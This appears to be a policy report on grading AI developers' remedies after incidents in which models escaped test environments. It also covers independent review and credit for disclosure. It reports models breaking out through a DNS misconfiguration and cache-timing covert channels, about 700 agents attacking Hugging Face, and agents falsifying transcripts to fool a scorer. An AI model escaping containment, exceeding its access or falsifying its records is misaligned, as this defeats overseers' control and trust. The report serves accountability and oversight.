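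The strong action was isolation. OpenAI said it designed its new network controls so that one compromised program or service would not be enough to reach the internet. But it had only started to implement the wider requirements, and was still holding a significant number of jobs involving Astra, its upcoming model, until they complied. OpenAI said it restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

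The new monitoring was an intermediate action. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each word or word fragment, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore continue for an hour after detection even if both targets are met.

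OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. That gives the company a lasting reason to reduce coverage once public attention fades, so graders should recheck coverage in later editions.

By September, OpenAI had removed live internet access from the training of its most capable models and given them an "offline world", a stored copy of web pages. On 20 September, a model still got out by exploiting a misconfiguration in the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that the model reached an outside chatbot.

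This escape came 33 days after OpenAI announced its August fixes. It counts as a recurrence because network isolation failed again, even though the flaw was different. The known harm was much smaller than in July, and OpenAI said it had contained the incident. But the company had said that a single compromise would not be enough for an escape, and the published accounts mention only one misconfiguration.

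Despite the escape, isolation was the right kind of remedy for OpenAI to choose. The company left a gap in it that more staff training would not have closed.

OpenAI paused training again, for 11 days, and had teams of its agents try to break out. Since July it had kept a few outside connections for logging, metrics and authentication, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them. They also escaped from virtual machines, which are supposed to separate a program from the computer it runs on. Agents in separate tasks could communicate by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

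During the August pause, OpenAI had also tested its own systems by attacking them. Either that test missed the September misconfiguration or somebody introduced it later, and a single test before a restart can't rule out either problem. OpenAI has since set aside computing power to test its containment continuously, which is a better safeguard.

OpenAI said that in the second exercise it found no way to get online that was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Routes that were difficult to use or visible to the monitors may therefore remain. A grader should look for the results of another round of attacks after the repairs. METR and Redwood had also found weaknesses in a separate review, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*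 (2026) reported in October that the two groups had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

By 18 November, the monitoring covered all internal deployments in which models use tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI was still training without live internet access. It intends to continue until better safeguards justify a change, but Engadget noted that OpenAI had not said what those safeguards would be. Without that, if OpenAI restores internet access, outsiders will not be able to tell whether it did so because the safeguards improved or because the restriction was inconvenient.

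OpenAI has also adopted safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. It described them as an aspiration in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September, and by November it listed them among its new processes. A safety case is a weak action if it only adds paperwork, and an intermediate one if a poor case stops a training run. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision it cites as an example of taking more time to meet its safety standards.

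### Anthropic's fixes and the incident from January

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests of their hacking skills. An outside partner built the tests and mistakenly left internet access open, although Claude was told in the prompts that it had none.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident with the same partner and the same kind of misconfiguration. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target in January 2026. The attack happened before any of the fixes described below, so it is not evidence that they failed. A grader who went by the disclosure date would wrongly group it with OpenAI's escape of 20 September as a recurrence after the remedy.

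The January incident counts against Anthropic's ability to detect lapses. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar pointed out that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August while preparing material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as serious. The attack had gone unnoticed for roughly seven months, so the lack of known incidents before July was no evidence that none had occurred.

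Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) covers both the response to the incidents and earlier work. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy as part of an effort that began in April, more than three months before the disclosure. A grader therefore shouldn't count the move as a remedy for the incidents.

The April effort included strong actions, such as blocking outgoing traffic from Anthropic's computing clusters by default. These actions didn't prevent the incidents because the incidents took place on a partner's systems. Anthropic acknowledged that the effort had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". Its filters against help with biological weapons had a similar gap. They did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months from May 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor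 chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A strong action works only where the company applies it, so graders should ask what it covers.

After the July disclosure, Anthropic halted outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation and most training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or an updated monitor.

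The main new safeguard in Anthropic's own tests is a classifier, a program that detects attempts to probe or escape the environment. It blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. This is close to a strong action because it doesn't wait for anyone to respond, whereas OpenAI's alerts leave staff to decide whether to pause. It isn't fully strong because the classifier can miss an attempt.

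Anthropic also asked for commitments from every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. By default, these partners should run the tests without internet access, verify the configuration each time, have the model try to escape beforehand and stop any run that goes beyond its scope. These would be strong and intermediate actions if Anthropic carried them out itself, but a partner's commitment to them is closer to a written rule. Anthropic could strengthen them by denying access to its models until an automatic check confirms that the environment is sealed.

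Partners should also state the limits of each exercise in the prompt. This is a weak action, but it takes little effort and addresses a plausible cause. In a similar incident with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had not told the agents how they could use the internet. According to OpenAI, the institute identified this as a possible contributing cause.

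Anthropic published unusually informative tests of its monitors. The new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents. A separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of the actions in the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Anthropic is improving this monitor and has temporarily added another.

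The evidence on the models themselves is mixed. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise with no permitted solution and measured how often each model did something severely harmful. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored lower still, at 21% and 22%, yet Opus 4.7 and an early version of Opus 4.6 had both attacked real targets. A lower score on this test is therefore little assurance that a model won't do the same.

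In a second simulation, the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 tried to escape in 15% and 0% of runs, compared with 56% for Opus 4.6 and 48% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic cautions against reading too much into the exact order of the models. It found no single root cause for the biased reasoning that let Mythos 5 carry on, and until it does, prevention will have to depend mostly on containment. Anthropic believes that isolating the tests from the internet as intended would have prevented all four incidents.

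### Temporary measures and unfinished ones

A pause removes the hazard completely, but only while it lasts. Its lasting value depends on what the company changes during the pause, so a longer one shouldn't automatically earn more credit. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged problems in more than 10% of them and reinstated those only after repairs. A grader can learn more from that result than from the length of the freeze.

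| Measure | Kind of measure | Status and date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: two-week training pause | Temporary | Over by 18 August |
| OpenAI: hold on its largest training run | Temporary | Lifted on 28 August |
| OpenAI: monitoring of internal models that use tools | Lasting, intermediate | In force by 18 November |
| OpenAI: training without live internet access | Strong, but with no stated condition for ending it | Failed on 20 September; stronger version in force since 1 October |
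| Anthropic: halt to outside hacking evaluations | Temporary | Over by 31 August |
| Anthropic: reassignment of engineers | Temporary, and earlier than the disclosure | Most teams had met their exit criteria by early summer |
| Anthropic: blocking classifier in its own hacking tests | Lasting, intermediate to strong | In force by 31 August |
| Anthropic: practices for outside testers | Lasting, dependent on partners | In use by 31 August |
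| Anthropic: review of remaining high-risk training environments | Lasting if the repairs stay in place | Unfinished on 31 August |

Companies often describe finished and unfinished work in the same paragraph. Anthropic, for example, wrote that it had moved its high-risk hacking tests to better-isolated environments and that it was "actively working" on other misconfigurations it had found. Graders should record the two separately and check the unfinished work in the next edition.

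### What a grader should ask for

To judge a fix, a grader needs to know exactly what changed, when the change took effect, how it performed in a test, and how much relevant activity has followed without a recurrence. The table covers these four points for each company's most important fix.

| | OpenAI: training without live internet access | Anthropic: blocking classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The change | An offline copy of the web, with barriers around each task and around the whole cluster | Stops an escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person |
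| Date in force | 1 October 2026 for the stronger version | By 31 August 2026, with no exact date in that day's account |
| Test result | Agents found several ways out, which OpenAI says it has closed | Reliably caught the behaviour in past incidents |
| Still needed | A test after the repairs and a count of later training runs | A test on new kinds of escape and a count of later evaluations |

The grader should record a fix without a date only as announced. Once the fix has a date and evidence that it covers the relevant systems, the grader can record it as in force, but should leave the case open until there is a test result and the fix has had enough exposure. The test should include attempts that the safeguard's builders had not seen.

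How much a barrier around AI agents has been tested depends on the number of runs. OpenAI's stronger containment had been in use for two months by the start of December, but outsiders can learn little from that unless they know how many agents ran behind the barriers.

We can roughly estimate how many runs a grader might need from Anthropic's figures. Its first search found unauthorised access in six of about 141,000 runs, or about one in 23,500. As with quiet years, n clean runs rule out only rates above about 3/n at 95% confidence, so a grader would need about 70,000 clean runs to show that the rate had fallen below the old one. The number needed is probably higher, because four of the six runs were attempts at the same exercise and failures evidently cluster.

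That is a large number for a hospital but perhaps not for an AI developer, since evaluators run these tests many thousands of times. Deliberate attacks on the safeguard can provide evidence faster, because most ordinary runs never test it.

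## What independent review adds

Nearly all the evidence on whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's fixes work comes from the two companies. Outsiders could test that evidence. But companies and journalists use the word "independent" for very different arrangements, so a grader should ask six questions about any review:

1. Who chose the reviewer?
2. Who pays?
3. What can the reviewer see, and for how long?
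4. Who decides which questions the reviewer may answer?
5. Who controls what the reviewer publishes?
6. Does the reviewer come back to check the fixes?

Independence in one respect doesn't make up for a lack of it in another. A reviewer who takes no money from the company may still see only the files it picked out, and even one with full access may have no right to publish any of what they see.

### The terms of the Hugging Face review

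*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms on which two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied the Hugging Face attack, and reports what they found.

| Question | Terms of the review |
|---|---|
| Choice of reviewer | OpenAI invited both organisations |
| Payment | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
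| Access | Six days at OpenAI over three visits; about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries; conversations with nine researchers |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions about the agents and their test |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, except a general description of the scope and terms |
| Return to check the fixes | Out of scope |

The period under review formally began on 26 June, though nearly all the data dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave the period as 7 to 13 July. The formal period included the missed warnings of 27 June and 5 July, but none of the seven questions concerned the staff. The reviewers had also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned remedies.

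According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had earlier said that a full investigation should examine, among other things, whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would deal with the causes. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first investigation could establish basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face review was of this narrower kind, and it left out the questions that matter most to a grader who wants to know whether the lapse will happen again.

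The reviewers' access improved a great deal during the review. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, and the reviewers started with about 80 transcripts that the company had selected. They received about 200 more during that visit, but wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions. When they then asked for broader data, OpenAI said that this would take substantial additional time and invited them back to work with what they had.

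On the second visit, the reviewers found that their transcripts covered only a minority of the agents' activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis, put the share at roughly 30% and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the reviewers already had. To test the new set, the reviewers took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They traced 93 to the exact action and another six to an agent or its script. They concluded that they now had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity.

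The reviewers discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts only once they had this fuller set of transcripts. A review that ended after the planned two days would have missed this. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the reviewers back twice, but the reviewers' freedom to describe the gaps in their data probably helped too, since a published complaint about missing transcripts would have embarrassed the company.

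The reviewers' private report quoted the agents' unedited reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI, which controlled publication, allowed thirty such quotations in the public version, so the reviewers paraphrased others. They stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Graders should look for a statement like this in any redacted review, because without one they can't tell a harmless deletion from a damaging one.

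The reviewers took no fee, but they still had something to lose, because they would need a company's permission to do another review. To their credit, they disclosed in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions.

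### What the reviewers found

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier accounts had suggested one or two attacking agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. The reviewers found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and found no agent that alerted one.

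At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained falsified command results. The falsifications that the reviewers found were small, obvious tests and seemed intended to fool the automated scorer, not people. The reviewers could not rule out having missed subtler changes. The finding matters for anyone who investigates a lapse from logs, because an agent may have altered them.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents were more interested in learning how the scorer worked than in stealing solutions, which differs from the account in OpenAI's technical report. They had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.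 The reviewers did not check these labels in detail and found the two motives hard to separate, so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis.

The reviewers' account, however, points to a different remedy. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be broken into in the required way. The agents that set out to cheat usually had one of these impossible tasks. They also treated a check on their methods as a risk, though OpenAI had never switched it on. A grader could therefore ask whether OpenAI has removed the impossible tasks, which an account of stolen answers would give no reason to ask.

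The reviewers also added to the evidence that the incident was not the outlier OpenAI called it. They were not allowed to investigate whether it belonged to a wider pattern, but they reported in another footnote that, according to several OpenAI researchers, the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. This evidence is second-hand and concerns message boards, not attacks on other companies.

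OpenAI wrote in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment had informed its own analysis. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so their assessment is not an endorsement of it. OpenAI also brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. A grader should give little weight to an adviser's validation until the adviser publishes what it examined and concluded.

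The weakest part of the review may be its tools. Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The reviewers did not catch them lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if they had. Using another developer's model for part of the work would have been a useful check, if OpenAI's confidentiality rules allowed it.

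### How much assurance a short review gives

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. They do not grade the company, so an audit at a high AAL could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Typical length | Basis for the conclusions | What the auditors could still miss | Estimated cost |
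|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, some internal information and the company's word | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Mainly direct evidence, with interviews across several departments | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
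| AAL-3, high | Several years | Continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several audit teams, surprise inspections and tamper-evident records | Entirely new ways to evade detection | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two highest levels still needed research. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimates are rough.

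The levels were designed for audits of systems and companies, so they are an imperfect fit for an investigation of one incident. The Hugging Face review probably reaches AAL-1 at most. It went further in some respects, because the reviewers read unedited reasoning and tested whether their data was complete. But they spent only six days on site and could not query the main model or retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also had to accept OpenAI's word that they were missing no critical step between 26 June and 6 July.

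To reach AAL-2, the review would have needed to cover more questions, not just spend more time on the same ones. Auditors at that level also compare a company's policies with what its staff do, so for this incident they would have to ask why the test continued after 27 June. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone examines one part of a company correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. A reader who knows only that METR reviewed the incident could easily make this mistake by assuming that METR found OpenAI's safeguards adequate.

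### Auditors the company did not pick

A study of industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat provides evidence that the terms of an audit change its results. Plants there had to submit regular environmental audits, and each hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants with the state's regulator.

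About half of the plants received randomly assigned auditors, who earned a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' work, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate reports. The other plants kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Under the new system, they were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was over the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest people. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

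The changes came as a package, so we can't tell from the experiment how much random assignment would achieve without the central fund or the repeat measurements. The regulator could also punish the plants, whereas a grader can only publish a lower grade. Nobody can rerun the Hugging Face attack the way a technician can measure a chimney again, but a second team could analyse a random sample of the same transcripts and compare its conclusions with the first team's. This check would be particularly useful for a review that relied on an unreliable AI model.

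When US prosecutors settle with a company, they sometimes require it to accept a corporate monitor, who checks for several years whether it makes the promised reforms. The company usually proposes candidates and pays the one prosecutors approve, but a monitor typically has wide access and returns repeatedly, which the Hugging Face reviewers' terms did not provide for.

The public learns much less from a monitor, because the reports usually stay confidential. The bank HSBC accepted a monitor in 2012 after failures in its money-laundering controls, and in 2017 a US appeals court kept the monitor's report sealed. A grader could give a monitor's work little weight without at least a public summary.

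Judges can also appoint monitors against a company's wishes. A judge appointed one for Apple in 2013 after finding that the company had conspired to raise e-book prices. Apple fought the monitor over his fees and his demands for interviews. The monitorship ended in 2015, when the Justice Department judged that Apple's compliance programme had improved enough. The case suggests that a monitor can do useful work without the company's goodwill, as long as a court backs the monitor.

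It is hard to tell whether monitors prevent repeat offences. Prosecutors tend to impose them on companies with serious problems, so a simple comparison with other companies would make monitors look ineffective. Secrecy also makes the research harder. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office found that the Justice Department had no measures of whether its settlements with companies, including those with monitors, were working.

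### Embedded evaluators and audits required by law

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company instead of visiting after an incident. This could give evaluators much more access, much earlier. An evaluator with the right access at OpenAI might have heard about the 27 June alert while the test was still running.

A company can call evaluators "embedded" without specifying who chooses them, who can dismiss them or what they may publish. Working beside the staff for months also creates loyalties. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between an auditor and a company it audits, in either direction, and that would suit embedded evaluators too. Until a company names its evaluators and publishes their terms and starting date, a grader should record the pledge only as announced. The next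 sign of progress would be a report in which the evaluators state what they asked to see and whether they saw it.

Both pledges are voluntary, as was the Hugging Face review. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive". The commenter argued that after a sufficiently severe incident, the law should require companies to give investigators the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

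Illinois became the first US state to require a regular audit of AI developers when its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Developers must retain an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The duty begins on 1 January 2028 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered and trivial for the largest developers.

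The law sets some of the audit's terms instead of leaving them to the developer. It includes rules on auditors' access and the publication of results, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a guide to the law by the software distributor Carahsoft, says that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and that a summary and a redacted report must appear within 30 days. Because the audit is annual, an auditor can also check whether last year's problem is still there.

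But the developer still hires the auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. An auditor that wants the 2029 contract has a reason to be lenient in 2028, even if it owns no shares in the developer. Illinois could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors from an approved list and paying them from a levy on developers.

A grader should count a clean compliance audit as evidence that the company follows its stated policies, and judge separately whether those policies are good enough.

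### Too few reviewers

If graders insisted on reviewers with both deep skill and complete independence from AI companies, they might find nobody to do the work. Most people who understand the most capable AI models work for the companies that build them, used to work there or hold their shares. Brundage and colleagues estimate that dedicated organisations employ only a few hundred people full time to evaluate the safety of such models. METR, for example, has between 21 and 50 employees.

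The shortage is a serious obstacle to AAL-3, which needs several teams for several years, but a weaker excuse for refusing a short review. If all three Hugging Face reviewers were present on all six days, they spent a total of 18 working days on site. One such review a year at each of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index would take 162 working days on site, less than one person's working year. Analysis and writing elsewhere would add to this, perhaps several times over, but a field with a few hundred people could still do the work.

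Reviewers also don't all need to be equally independent of the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor should own no shares in the company, while a recent employee could answer a narrow technical question under the lead's supervision and disclose any shares. Interviewing managers about why they restarted a test requires experience of investigations more than knowledge of model training. Accident investigators or auditors from other industries could do these interviews, which the Hugging Face review left out.

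Independent funding for reviews is easier to arrange than independent expertise. Insurers or regulators could pay the same few experts, or an industry levy could fund them. There is little direct evidence on which of these would work best for AI. Reviewers paid from a common fund would still depend on companies for access, so the fund would work better alongside a legal right to enter.

### Credit for a limited review

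A grader should give credit for the questions that an independent review answered, regardless of the reviewer's reputation. One simple method is to split that credit equally among four questions: what happened, why the company failed to stop it, whether the fix works, and whether it still works at a later check.

The Hugging Face review would earn OpenAI most of the first quarter of the credit. Its reviewers established the main facts from nearly complete data, although they depended on an unreliable tool. The review would earn none of the second quarter, because the staff's decisions were out of scope. METR and Redwood later examined OpenAI's containment and found weaknesses, but by October they had not verified the repairs, so OpenAI would not yet earn the third quarter. If the grader allowed independent review to take at most 20% off a penalty, OpenAI would have earned a reduction of no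 more than 5%.

A company that lets independent reviewers in should get the same penalty reduction whether their findings help or embarrass it. If the findings show that the lapse was worse than it seemed, the grader can raise the original penalty. But if bad findings also cancelled the credit for letting reviewers in, companies would learn to invite only reviewers who were unlikely to find anything.

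## How much credit a remedy should earn

An independent review might take up to 20% off a penalty, but a company can also disclose a lapse early, explain it and repair the safeguard that failed. A grader has to decide how much credit these steps can earn in total. The total should be large enough to give companies a reason to report lapses that outsiders would never find, but small enough that a company can't release a model early, apologise well and lose almost nothing. US courts and prosecutors have set surprisingly generous figures for this kind of credit.

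### A fine with and without the deductions

Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), a federal judge fining a company starts from a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table of offence levels, the company's gain from the offence, and the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The judge then works out a culpability score.

| Factor | Points |
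|---|---|
| Starting score | 5 |
| Managers took part in the offence, condoned it or deliberately ignored it | +1 to +5, depending mainly on the company's size |
| Offence began or continued less than 10 years after a ruling on similar misconduct | +1 |
| The same, but less than 5 years after the ruling | +2 instead |
| Offence violated a court order or probation | +1 or +2 |
| Company obstructed justice | +3 |
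| Effective compliance programme at the time of the offence | −3 |
| Company reported the offence, cooperated and accepted responsibility | −5 |
| Company cooperated and accepted responsibility | −2 instead |
| Company only accepted responsibility | −1 instead |

The score determines two multipliers, which set the minimum and maximum fine. At a score of 5, the range is 1 to 2 times the base fine. Each further point adds 0.2 to the lower multiplier and 0.4 to the upper one, until they reach 2 and 4 at a score of 10. At a score of 0 or below, the multipliers are 0.05 and 0.20.

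The 2025 table gives $20 million for an offence at level 30. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2026 Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines, Policy Statements, and Official Commentary* (2026) raises that to $25 million to keep up with inflation, but only for offences from 1 November 2026 onwards. An offence in July 2026 would still have a base fine of $20 million, unless the gain or the loss was larger. The next table assumes that neither was larger and that no manager was involved.

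| What the company did | First offence | Repeat within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that earns a deduction | $20m to $40m | $28m to $56m |
| Cooperated and accepted responsibility | $12m to $24m | $20m to $40m |
| Also reported the offence promptly, before anyone was about to expose it | $1m to $4m | $8m to $16m |
| Also had an effective compliance programme | $1m to $4m | $1m to $4m |

The deductions take 96% off the repeat offender's minimum fine. They also remove the difference between a repeat offender and a first offender, because the two points for the earlier offence no longer affect the range once the score reaches zero. A judge can still consider a score below zero when choosing a fine within the range, and according to the manual, a repeat of similar misconduct casts doubt on the compliance programme. But if a grader copied the points system, a second lapse could add nothing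 to the penalty as long as the company responded well. It is safer to apply the repeat multiplier to the penalty first and then the credit.

The score also has no separate deduction for repairs. A company gets the three-point deduction for a compliance programme only if it had one when the offence occurred. A company with 50 or more employees goes on probation if it still has no programme at sentencing. That gives it a reason to build one late, but doing so doesn't lower its score. An AI grader can't copy this approach, because readers mostly want to know whether the repair works.

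A separate rule on gains keeps such large discounts from making crime profitable. The court adds to the fine any profit from the offence that the company has not paid back as compensation or spent on putting the harm right. If the company in the example made $10 million from the offence, at best it would owe $11 million to $14 million.

Few companies that reach sentencing earn the larger deductions. Courts applied the fine rules to 36 organisations in fiscal year 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations*. None got credit for reporting its own offence, and one got credit for its compliance programme. Fifteen cooperated, 14 only accepted responsibility, and seven did none of these things. Companies that report their own offences can often avoid prosecution, which keeps them out of sentencing figures, so the lack of reporting credit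 in these cases doesn't mean that companies ignore the incentive to report.

### Discounts from prosecutors and regulators

In March 2026, the Department of Justice released its first department-wide corporate enforcement policy, which covers all criminal cases except certain antitrust violations. The department said the policy would give companies an incentive to come forward. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) lists four conditions under which prosecutors will decline to charge a company: it disclosed the misconduct voluntarily, it cooperated fully, it remedied the problem in good time, and there are no aggravating circumstances. The department expects the remedy to include a root-cause analysis, action on the causes identified, and discipline for the staff responsible.

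A company that narrowly misses these conditions usually gets an agreement not to prosecute, with 50% to 75% off the bottom of the sentencing range. One example, from LexBlog, is a company that reported in good faith after the department already knew of the misconduct. In the July 2026 case, a first offender in that position would have a range of $12 million to $24 million, so it would pay $3 million to $6 million. Its cooperation would count toward both the culpability score and the percentage taken off.

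Under the prosecutors' policy, earlier offences count as an aggravating circumstance if the company resolved a criminal case of any kind in the past five years, or one based on similar misconduct at any time. The Sentencing Guidelines, by contrast, stop adding points for similar misconduct after ten years. But the prosecutors' policy is more flexible, because prosecutors can still decline to charge a repeat offender if its disclosure, cooperation and repairs outweigh its record.

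The 2025 version of the Department of Justice's policy required companies that avoided charges to give up their gains, as the sentencing rules do, and to compensate victims. The department also promised to publish every decision not to bring charges. The 2026 version also tells prosecutors to explain in each agreement why the company got the credit it did. AI graders could adopt this requirement to explain credit immediately, and it would have cleared up the confusion over why reviewers gave Alibaba credit for its response to the ROME incident.

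The EU AI Act sets no percentage reductions for remedies. For most fines, Article 99 requires national authorities to consider, among other things, whether the company reported the infringement itself, how far it cooperated to put things right, and what it did to reduce the harm to the people affected. But when the problem lies in a general-purpose model, the developers in the Future of Life Institute's index mostly face Article 101, which lets the European Commission fine the model's provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The only factors it lists for setting the fine are the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, proportionality, and any commitments the provider has made to the Commission or in a code of practice.

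The Commission can therefore adjust a fine to the facts, but a developer can't calculate in advance how much a quick disclosure would reduce it. That weakens the incentive to disclose just when an executive is deciding whether to tell anyone.

### Evidence from polluters that reported themselves

The best evidence on whether discounts get companies to report lapses comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under its audit policy, a company that discovers a violation through its own checks, reports it within 21 days and normally corrects it within 60 can avoid all of the part of the fine that is based on the violation's seriousness. A company without a systematic programme of checks can get 75% off that part. The agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rules. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm, and repeats of the same or a closely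 related violation at the same site within three years.

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves under this policy if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), they found that facilities that reported themselves went on to comply better with the rules and improve their environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile shifted their attention away from these facilities, and the results suggested that this was justified.

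Facilities chose whether to report, so some of the improvement may have come from managers who had already decided to clean up. A third study by Short and Toffel, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), however, found that companies were more likely to keep promises to police themselves when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and less likely when they had poor records. Companies also choose which violations to report, and Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, who examined the audit policy in 2004, found that the typical self-reported violation was fairly minor.

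For AI graders, this suggests that credit for disclosure works best when companies also face a real chance of being exposed. Graders have no inspectors, so that chance has to come from journalists, whistleblowers, outside researchers and, if companies keep their pledges, embedded evaluators. Graders should also expect companies to disclose small lapses more readily than large ones. Credit should reduce the penalty for the disclosed lapse and never add to the overall grade, or a company could raise its grade by disclosing trivial lapses.

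### When reporting pays

Disclosure needs to earn enough credit that a company can expect a smaller penalty for reporting a lapse than for hiding it. Let q be the chance that a hidden lapse comes out anyway, k the number by which the grader multiplies the penalty if the company is found to have hidden the lapse, and c the share of the penalty that disclosure removes. A company that reports a lapse receives 1 − c times the original penalty, while one that hides it receives q × k times the original penalty on average. Reporting therefore brings the smaller expected penalty when c is greater than 1 − qk.

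| Chance that a hidden lapse comes out | Break-even credit, same penalty if exposed | Break-even credit, double penalty if exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 25% | 75% | 50% |
| 10% | 90% | 80% |

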